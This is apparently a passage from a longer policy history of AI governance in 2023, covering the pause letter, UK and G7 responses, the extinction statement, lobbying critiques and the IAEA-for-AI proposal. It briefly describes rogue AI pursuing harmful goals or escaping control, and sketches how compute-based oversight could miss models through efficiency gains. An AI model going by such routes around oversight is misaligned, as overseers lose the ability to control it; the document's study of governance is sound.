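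This was partly a dispute about priorities, but the four also disagreed with the institute about what causes the harm. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes it to the people and corporations who deploy automated systems. If they are right, stopping the training of larger models would not address the cause, and regulators should instead demand transparency and accountability from companies and prevent exploitative labour practices. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by two computer scientists, similarly argues that misinformation, safety problems and effects on work are all real risks, but not in the way the institute implied.

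The two camps overlapped somewhat, since a person could worry about both present-day AI and human survival. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected to the institute's use of her work, because she had argued that AI already in wide use posed serious risks. But the paper's title describes current and near-term AI as a potential existential risk factor.

Other critics thought a pause would fail or do harm. According to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023), LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research team Google Brain, called it premature in an online discussion, and Bill Gates and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt also opposed it. Ng considered the fears sensationalised. He argued that companies would not stop unless governments forced them to, that doing so would harm competition and innovation, and that six months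 would make little difference to a project that would take decades. Some supporters also doubted that a pause could work. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed the letter on the first day but told Murray, who was writing for the university, that he was unsure anyone could implement a real pause worldwide.

The Future of Life Institute replied on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market, and that its request concerned only a very small pool of developers. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who feared a general halt, but it does not address the complaint from Gebru and her co-authors, which was about systems already on the market.

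Compliance with a pause would also have been hard to check. The letter covered systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the institute's reply referred to models "larger" than GPT-4. These are different thresholds, since a smaller model can be more capable if its developer trains it better. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret. Inspectors would therefore have had no agreed threshold to enforce. No leading developer announced a pause.

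### Britain waits, and the G7 talks about copyright

On 29 March, the day the letter made the news, the UK government published its plans for regulation in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, which at first would have no legal force. The government thought it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, because this might stifle innovation and keep businesses from adopting AI.

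Ministers accepted that language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it, and that researchers disagreed about how these models worked and what they could do. These were arguably reasons to regulate developers, but the government was more afraid of hampering them by making them responsible for whatever third parties did with their models.

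It also mentioned existential risk, though only in a box about how to assess risks. The box listed "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity risks as examples of "high impact but low probability" dangers, which a central team should monitor. This went further than the July 2022 paper, which advised regulators about "hypothetical" risks. Still, it is hard to credit ChatGPT with the change, because the same government had already written about non-aligned general AI in 2021.

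The pages on language models show ChatGPT's influence more clearly. In them, officials suggested that the government could monitor such models by the compute used to train them, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size, and asked the public for views. The Future of Life Institute asked governments to track computing power in the same month. So ministers who considered action premature already had available at least one practical measure for the most capable models before heads of government took up the risk of extinction.

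The G7's digital and technology ministers met a month later in Takasaki, Japan. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), adopted on 30 April, deals mostly with subjects other than AI, such as data flows, undersea cables and competition. It has a single paragraph on generative AI, which produces text or images. The ministers saw a need to "take stock" of the technology's opportunities and challenges, and planned discussions that "could include" governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

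The G7 ministers did not mention mass deaths, extinction or loss of control. They opposed the "misuse and abuse of AI", by which they meant using it to undermine democratic values, suppress free expression and threaten human rights, not to build weapons. They also promised to keep promoting "safety and trust", a very broad phrase. Their attached action plan on AI was about technical standards and making national rules compatible. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis of that spring's G7 statements by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise finds little concern with risks inherent in the technology, such as its unpredictability.

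### Separating the products from the warnings

By the end of April, ChatGPT had been available to ministers for five months and GPT-4 for more than six weeks. Governments and companies had plainly turned their attention to these models. Officials in London and Takasaki wrote about them directly, but mostly as a matter of growth, copyright, disinformation and unclear legal responsibility. The products seem to have put generative AI, but not catastrophic risk, on the agenda.

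The timing makes these texts imperfect evidence of how governments responded to the letter. Governments draft such texts over months, and the British government could not have answered a letter that became news on the day its own text came out. The G7 digital ministers had a month, which is short for a negotiation, and digital ministers do not usually deal with threats to human survival. Still, they included a paragraph on generative AI, so they could have added a sentence on losing control of it. The pause letter was a warning, so warnings alone were evidently not enough to change an international text, at least not within weeks.

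The letter had some effect in the British Parliament. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones predicted that the government's plan would amount to "toothless exhortation". Ministers, meanwhile, committed £100 million in April to a taskforce on foundation models, whose first purpose was to build British capability and encourage adoption.

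The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, responded to the government's consultation with *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, which noted that concern about risks to whole societies had grown since March. By the time it responded, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind these models, had resigned from Google to speak about its dangers, and researchers and executives had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the call for a pause.

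## May and June 2023: how extinction warnings reached heads of government

The Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in March 2023 and then had to wait for governments to react. The warnings of May and June reached heads of government faster, because several of the people behind them could get a meeting with a president or prime minister. Some of them ran the leading AI companies, and others already worked in Downing Street.

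### Scientists in public, advisers in private

Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google became news on 1 May. Hinton had worked for decades on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT, and one of his former students, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Hinton wanted to speak freely about the risks and said he had some regrets about his life's work. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines would not become smarter than people for 30 to 50 years or longer, but no longer thought so. His expertise made the risks harder to dismiss as science fiction, and his departure from Google made it harder to accuse him of promoting a product.

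Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, set out his reasoning on 22 May in an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He argued that if the brain is a kind of machine, engineers can in principle build a computer that learns as well as people do, and that it would outdo them because computers have technical advantages over brains. Someone could give such a system a harmful goal on purpose, or a harmless-sounding goal that it pursues by harmful means.

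It is hard to show that any head of government changed course because of what the two men said in public, but a person who was there has described a private conversation between Hinton and a minister. According to *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation (Dunn, 2026), Hinton warned the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart about superintelligence shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Officials had been imagining chatbots going out of control and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton took that seriously but was more worried about persuasion. He reportedly told Burghart that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and that nobody thought Trump was superintelligent.

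Henry de Zoete was much closer to the prime minister. He had worked on the Brexit campaign and, in Silicon Valley, with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman before he arrived in Downing Street in 2022. Dunn reports that de Zoete told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had visited the White House to warn that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Rishi Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice.

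If this is right, de Zoete's contribution was to arrange for Sunak to meet the right people, and he didn't have to persuade Sunak himself. Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley and was easy to interest. It also helped that nobody else in government was clearly in charge of AI. Dunn lists more than half a dozen units that worked on AI policy after ChatGPT came out, none of which could direct other departments. This allowed a few people close to the prime minister to have a lot of influence. One of them was Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Sunak and, according to TIME, later led the negotiations at the Bletchley summit.

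Dunn's account calls for some caution, because Dunn wrote it three years after the events and relied mostly on anonymous sources, some of whom may like to think they were early to the issue.

### The White House, 4 May

On 4 May the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials at the White House. President Joe Biden dropped by and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger" (Fortune, 2023).

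In the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), officials named risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but they did not say publicly that the danger included extinction. The discussion covered how open the companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate those systems, and how to protect them from attackers. Evaluation matters as much to someone who fears a biased hiring program as to someone who fears losing control of AI, so its place on the agenda doesn't show which worry was stronger. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also attended, which suggests that officials were at least thinking about misuse by hostile states or terrorists.

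Meta was not invited to the meeting. An official said it was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products (Fortune, 2023). Meta was repeatedly absent during these months, which matters for the later argument about whether "the industry" was behind the extinction warnings.

By June, top administration officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week, and they wanted the companies to make commitments on its risks. But they described those risks in much the same terms as they had before the chief executives came.

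### Downing Street, 24 May

Less than three weeks later, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in London to meet Sunak and Chloe Smith, the technology secretary. Their joint statement that day, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as safety measures, voluntary steps the companies might take and ways countries could work together on AI safety.

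TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives another account of the meeting, from two people with knowledge of it. The two sides began by talking politely about economic opportunities in the cabinet room. Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that, as he understood it, equated the risk of AI with that of pandemics or nuclear war. He invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to promise his government early access to their models.

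The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, did not publish that declaration until 30 May, six days after the meeting.

Sunak may have known about the statement in advance. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the three men could well have signed before 24 May, and one of them or an adviser could have told him about it. Alternatively, TIME's informants, who were recalling a meeting from well over a year before, may have merged it with a later conversation. Sunak is unlikely to have meant the pause letter, since none of the three had signed it. Without minutes, there is no way to choose between the first two explanations.

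The accounts also differ on who proposed a summit. According to TIME, Sunak invited the three chief executives to an event that Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico article, write that the chief executives argued that Britain could lead one. Both could be true, for example if officials already had the idea and the chief executives encouraged it. The idea predated the meeting, since a House of Lords committee had proposed a summit in 2018 and Boris Johnson's government had held a technology forum in 2021. The joint statement does not mention a summit, though in it Sunak presented Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion". The November date looks like hindsight, since the Financial Times headline on the June announcement gave the date only as autumn.

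Critics would later argue that the companies had steered British policy, so it would be useful to know whether Sunak or the chief executives proposed the summit. If the chief executives did, they helped to choose the forum in which governments would discuss their companies, rather than only being invited to it.

Only the participants, the date and the fact that they discussed existential threats are certain, because both sides confirmed them in a joint statement that day. British officials had put the words "existential threats" in a government text before the extinction statement was published, so its publication cannot have put the subject on Sunak's agenda. The extinction statement could have done so only if word of it had spread privately beforehand.

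Altman and Amodei attended the meetings in both Washington and London, and on Dunn's account their companies had warned the White House first, but only the British wrote about existential threats. Access to leaders therefore explains less than it seems to. Sunak wanted an international role in a technology that Britain did not control. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and Dunn argues that this left Sunak no choice but to bring others together for discussions. Biden did not need such a role. His administration had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and had civil rights groups to answer to.

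### Altman's tour

Altman's visit to London was part of a tour that began in Japan, and by early June he had met Sunak and the leaders of Spain, Poland, Germany and France (Newman, Miller and Hughes, 2023, *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators*). On 1 June he met Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and he planned to go on to Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea. He told officials that without rules AI could lead to a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war or a pandemic, and that the most powerful systems needed an international inspectorate like the IAEA. In Abu Dhabi he said, "We face existential risk" (Associated Press, *OpenAI CEO suggests global agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*, South China Morning Post).

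Altman was less keen on the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament was about to vote on. It would have required developers of foundation models to disclose when content was machine-generated, prevent illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material they trained on. Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if the requirements were too onerous, but on 26 May, after what he called a productive week of conversations, he said the company had no plans to leave.

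Sam Altman's critics pointed out that the agency he wanted would exempt most existing AI and concentrate on existential risk, while the European bill dealt with products OpenAI was already selling. Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown University, advised people to ask how any executive's enthusiasm for oversight "fit into the corporation's plans for profit-making". At a meeting of American and European officials on 30 and 31 May, the algorithm auditor Gemma Galdón-Clavell complained that science-fiction threats were distracting policymakers from harms they already understood. Brando Benifei, one of the members of the European Parliament leading on the bill, told Newman and colleagues that existential threats should not be underestimated but were no reason to delay regulating the AI "that is here now".

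There is little sign that the tour changed anyone's plans. After meeting Altman, von der Leyen tweeted about mitigating risks and building trust, and said that AI firms "need to play their part". The European Parliament still added duties for general-purpose systems to the bill in June. Japan, which had been friendly to generative AI, issued guidance against OpenAI over sensitive personal data within weeks of his visit. But the tour did quickly make the idea of existential risk familiar to many presidents and prime ministers, who heard it from the head of the company whose product they had tried.

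### One sentence

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a signed statement of 22 words, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability or date, did not explain how AI might kill everyone, and asked for no particular policy.

The Center deliberately kept the statement short, explaining that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks even as discussion of AI's other dangers grew. It wanted to create "common knowledge", which means that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. This matters when speaking up alone is embarrassing. A minister who worried privately about extinction in April 2023 could remember the laughter when Boris Johnson mentioned terminators at the UN, but by June could point to Hinton.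 The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* describes the aim as moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that a politician can express without seeming extreme.

The statement's short text also kept the coalition together. Bill Gates signed it although he had opposed the six-month pause, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who could hardly have signed a demand that they stop training new models. About 350 people had signed when the Center published the statement on 30 May. They included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leader from Meta, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Because the Center checked signatures, it avoided the forged names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

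Some of the less famous signatories may have mattered more to diplomats, because their signatures made the worry hard to dismiss as a Californian one. They included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who would speak at the UN Security Council in July; Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence; Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

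To win such wide agreement, the sentence had to avoid committing anyone to anything specific. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten could sign it, as could someone who put it at one in a thousand and thought that was still too high. The word "alongside" does not imply that the dangers are equally large or likely, though the Center blurred this in its own headline, which announced a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

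### San Francisco, 20 June

Three weeks after the statement came out, Biden met a group of experts at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. If the statement had changed how the White House talked about AI, the change would probably have shown at this meeting.

In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) spoke about protecting privacy, addressing bias and disinformation, and making sure AI systems are safe before release. He mentioned risks to society, the economy and national security, but not extinction. He compared AI mainly to social media, which he said had already shown the harm a powerful technology can do without safeguards. He ended by saying that he had a lot to learn and asking the press to leave.

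The choice of guests helps to explain the subjects discussed. The press pool report archived by The American Presidency Project (2023) lists eight. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and Jim Steyer runs Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The others were Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Oren Etzioni, the political scientist Rob Reich, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and Sal Khan of the online school Khan Academy. None is among the prominent signatories the Center for AI Safety advertised. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) noted that the group included some of the loudest critics of big technology companies.

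Harris described the closed part of the meeting to KALW (2023), a local radio station. He said the group discussed discrimination, police who rely on faulty face recognition, and public money for AI that could help with cancer drugs or climate change. They spent a lot of time on "truth, trust and democracy". Harris had been warning about the dangers of AI for years, but he didn't report any discussion of extinction, though somebody may have raised it.

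Biden also met people closer to the industry. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and a signatory of the extinction statement, hosted him at a private fundraiser that day, according to Engadget's *President Biden meets with AI tech leaders in San Francisco*. The day before, Biden had attended two other fundraisers, one co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI. What Scott and Hoffman told him about AI, if anything, is unknown.

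### Leaders repeat the sentence

António Guterres took up the statement within two weeks. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* on 12 June, Guterres (2023) told reporters that alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and "loudest from the developers who designed it". He said scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", a stronger claim than the signatories had made, and that the world had to take them seriously.

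But Guterres had called the briefing to discuss hate and lies on digital platforms, and he used the statement to draw attention to harms that already existed. He immediately added that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing, then spoke four sentences about present harms, each ending with the word "now".

Von der Leyen quoted the sentence in full in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. Sunak quoted it almost word for word at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, according to The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023). He added that he did not want to be alarmist. The same day, his government published a paper from its science office that found "insufficient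 evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, a very modest finding because the same could be said of many dangers that nobody plans for.

Three offices on two continents used the same unusual wording, so they had almost certainly all read the statement and thought it worth borrowing. This is much weaker evidence that the statement changed a decision, because politicians also quote experts to support what they have already decided to do. In the clearest case, Sunak discussed existential threats in May and announced the summit in early June, then quoted the statement nearly five months later, when he needed to explain to the public why he was holding the summit.

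The case that the statement influenced timing is stronger. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit, about a week after the statement appeared. The announcement might have looked eccentric in April, but by then it looked like a response to the news. In a speech on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about the most extreme risks, and Guterres also invoked the people who built the technology that day. Both men relied on who had signed the statement, which contains almost no argument. This suggests that the signatories' names mattered more than the statement's reasoning.

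Leaders quoted the extinction warning in speeches, where a single office controls the text. At Bletchley, governments had to agree on a shared text, and they left out the word "extinction".

### Who paid, and who stood to gain

By October, critics were offering a less flattering explanation of how extinction had become a concern for top politicians. Brendan Bordelon of Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give very high priority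 to preventing human extinction.

The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Each of the three senators who led on AI for Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety in late 2022, some months before the Center organised its statement, and more than $15 million to the think tank RAND in April and May 2023.

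The same people had ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. One of the foundation's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

Critics found similar connections in London, where researchers linked to effective altruism "largely dominate" the work on advanced AI, according to Bordelon. Byline Times (2023) pointed to Paul Christiano, a member of the British taskforce and the head of ARC, which had tested GPT-4. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, he was advising the foundation and living with Karnofsky. The technology department did not answer when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The campaign group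 The Citizens noted in its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First.

Besides showing connections, the critics needed to explain how companies could profit from telling governments that their product might kill everyone. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that lawmakers who are thinking about extinction spend less time on bias, copyright and privacy, where rules would cost the companies money now. She also said that a government licence to develop advanced AI, which people worried about extinction tended to favour, would suit firms that could afford the lawyers and the tests. Altman had asked Congress for licensing, and a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff in April. Suresh Venkatasubramanian,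 a co-author of the White House's AI Bill of Rights blueprint, thought the distraction especially harmful because Congress rarely returns to a technology and might have only one chance to regulate it.

Open Philanthropy and Horizon rejected most of this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, though Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks". Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Anthropic's Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners".

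Levine also argued that licences would help start-ups that build less dangerous systems, not the leading companies, because the rules would burden those that build frontier models. He is probably right about start-ups that stay small. But a challenger that wants to overtake OpenAI would eventually have to build a frontier model, and would then face the same costs with less money to pay them. Whether licensing protects the leaders therefore depends on how expensive the licence is compared with training the model, which neither side tried to estimate. Neither Britain nor the United States introduced such a licence in 2023, so the leading companies did not get this protection that year.

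The statement's list of signatories counts against the charge. Of the first 50 signatories, 22 held posts at universities or research academies and 21 worked for technology companies. The signatories included climate scientists and a constitutional lawyer, who had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI from competitors. A university post doesn't prove independence, since academics can own shares or take grants, and Hinton had worked for Google until that spring. Still, many signatories had nothing visible to gain, and AI researchers had been expressing similar concerns in surveys since 2016, before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

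Companies in the industry also had differing interests. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained to British officials about their focus on safety. "You're putting people off AI," the official recalled him saying. Meta had invested heavily in AI and evidently thought that talk of catastrophe was bad for business.

Money alone also doesn't explain where the warnings took hold. Bordelon traced tens of millions of dollars to Washington, yet Biden said nothing about extinction at either of his meetings. In London, a handful of advisers and three visiting executives seem to have been enough for the warnings to take hold. Donors and companies clearly bought or enjoyed access that Buolamwini's allies mostly lacked, at least in Britain, and the public was entitled to know more about it than it did. But there is little evidence that they were pursuing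 profit rather than acting on sincere belief, which can crowd out other subjects just as effectively. Their motives also don't determine whether the danger is real.

The charge has persisted and spread across the political spectrum. Although AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, says it takes long-term risks seriously, it complains in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that effective altruism receives "outsized resources" because it suits Silicon Valley's ambitions. Two months later, Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune on a similar attack by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who wanted less regulation.

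Critics can also point to Sunak's later career. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) reports that he now has advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft. This proves nothing about his intentions in 2023, but his policy did suit the companies. In his October speech, he said that developers should not be "marking their own homework" and then that Britain would not "rush to regulate" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*). The companies would face government testers but no new law. However, his government had already called it premature to regulate foundation models in March, two months before the three chief executives met in the cabinet room.

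## June 2023: the Secretary-General backs an agency modelled on the IAEA

On 22 May 2023, two days before the three chief executives met Sunak, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. Three weeks later António Guterres said he was favourable to the idea. Unlike the one-sentence statement on extinction, which came out in between, the post made a proposal that governments could accept or reject.

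### What OpenAI proposed

Altman and his colleagues used "superintelligence" to mean future systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of a resource such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. It could find these projects by tracking compute and energy use. Companies could adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them.

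The three also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project for them, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The second option is close to what the Future of Life Institute had called for in March, except that developers would slow down rather than stop.

Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits. OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the same standards to these systems would "water down" the focus on dangerous ones. That is a fair point about how inspectors should spend their time, but the exemption also meant that the plan would place no burden on OpenAI in 2023.

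Altman and his colleagues rejected stopping superintelligence altogether because that would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. But an agency that has to find every project above a threshold would also need to monitor data centres around the world. Its job would be easier than enforcing a ban as long as only a few companies can afford such projects, but the three wrote in the same paragraph that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year.

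### What Guterres said

Guterres responded on 12 June, at his briefing on online hate and lies, where he also warned against letting generative AI distract from present harms. He told reporters he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). He called the model "very interesting", but added that governments, not he or his staff, would have to decide whether to set up such an agency.

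Guterres did not mention the agency in his prepared remarks. He referred to an "Accord on the global governance of AI" without explaining it, and spent most of his time on a code of conduct for digital platforms that he hoped governments and companies would follow voluntarily. When he did speak about the agency, he used the conditional, but the headlines were firmer.

The Secretary-General had a more definite plan for what he could do himself, which was to create a high-level advisory body to "seriously prepare" the UN's initiatives on AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He also supported Sunak's plan for a summit, but wanted "serious work" to come first. Sunak liked the idea of an agency too, according to Global News, and hoped Britain would be the home of global AI safety regulation.

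A world body for AI was not a new idea. The academic paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had proposed an international AI organisation that would start as a place for debate and gradually take on a regulatory role. Guterres had proposed an advisory body the same year. Specialists therefore had some ideas ready before ChatGPT, as Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict, but no government had taken up the more ambitious ones.

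### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the General Assembly in 1953, and its statute took effect in 1957. The statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Countries get help with reactors, medicine and farming, and in return they let inspectors in.

Most of the inspectors' authority now comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. According to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body that Guterres set up, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain,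 France and China) may keep their weapons, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they offer.

The system is a kind of bookkeeping. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and its plants record what comes in and goes out. Inspectors then measure samples, put seals on containers, install cameras and compare the results with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

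If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 104.5 kg, the missing half kilogram may be a measurement error. A gap of 8 kg would be alarming, because the IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for a bomb.

The weak point of IAEA inspections is material that a state doesn't declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The IAEA responded with an optional additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and more information. The agency can't use force itself, but if a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

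Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that the IAEA itself failed. Their strongest evidence is North Korea, which the agency's board referred to the UN Security Council in 1993 and which tested a bomb in 2006. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Both can be true, since detecting a violation doesn't stop it. A few failures over half a century may still be a good record for nuclear weapons, but the same record would be much less reassuring if a single AI system that escaped control could do irreversible harm.

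### What AI inspectors would count

In July, Guterres told the Security Council that three things make AI hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, can move around the world "while leaving very little trace". And private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Each of these is a problem for the comparison with the IAEA, though Guterres did not present them as objections to an agency.

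The most obvious problem with applying the IAEA's approach to AI is that copying a trained model leaves no trace. The model is a file of numbers, and anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it without using it up, so inspectors can't account for copies the way they account for plutonium.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge who has worked out the idea in some detail, answers that the finished model may be intangible but the process of making it is not. Training takes a huge number of specialised chips, and inspectors could count those. By 2024, several governments had settled on about 10²⁶ operations of training compute as the level that calls for extra scrutiny. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a large training run might use 40%. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer would therefore need

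10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide in one place because of the electricity and cooling they need. Belfield wrote that if the trends of 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. The chips are also hard to buy secretly because so few companies can make them. Belfield counted only one to three companies at many steps in their production, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

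Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a chip training a dangerous model looks the same as one answering homework questions. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets, but the auditor would still have to investigate what the chip is doing.

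Guterres's point about availability leads to a more serious difficulty. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 10²⁵ in 2027. An agency with a fixed compute threshold would miss such models. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems, and the agency would then miss them even sooner. Lowering the threshold would bring in many more developers, and the agency would lose the advantage of watching only a handful of companies.

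The case for counting compute is therefore strongest for the first models to reach a new level of ability, and weakens as others catch up. Counting compute would still be of some use if governments used the delay to prepare defences. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for huge data centres.

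### Whom they would inspect, and why states would let them

The leading role of private companies in AI is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. The IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear plants in several countries under its agreements with governments. An AI agency could inspect companies' data centres in the same way, provided that each government had the legal power to make its companies admit inspectors.

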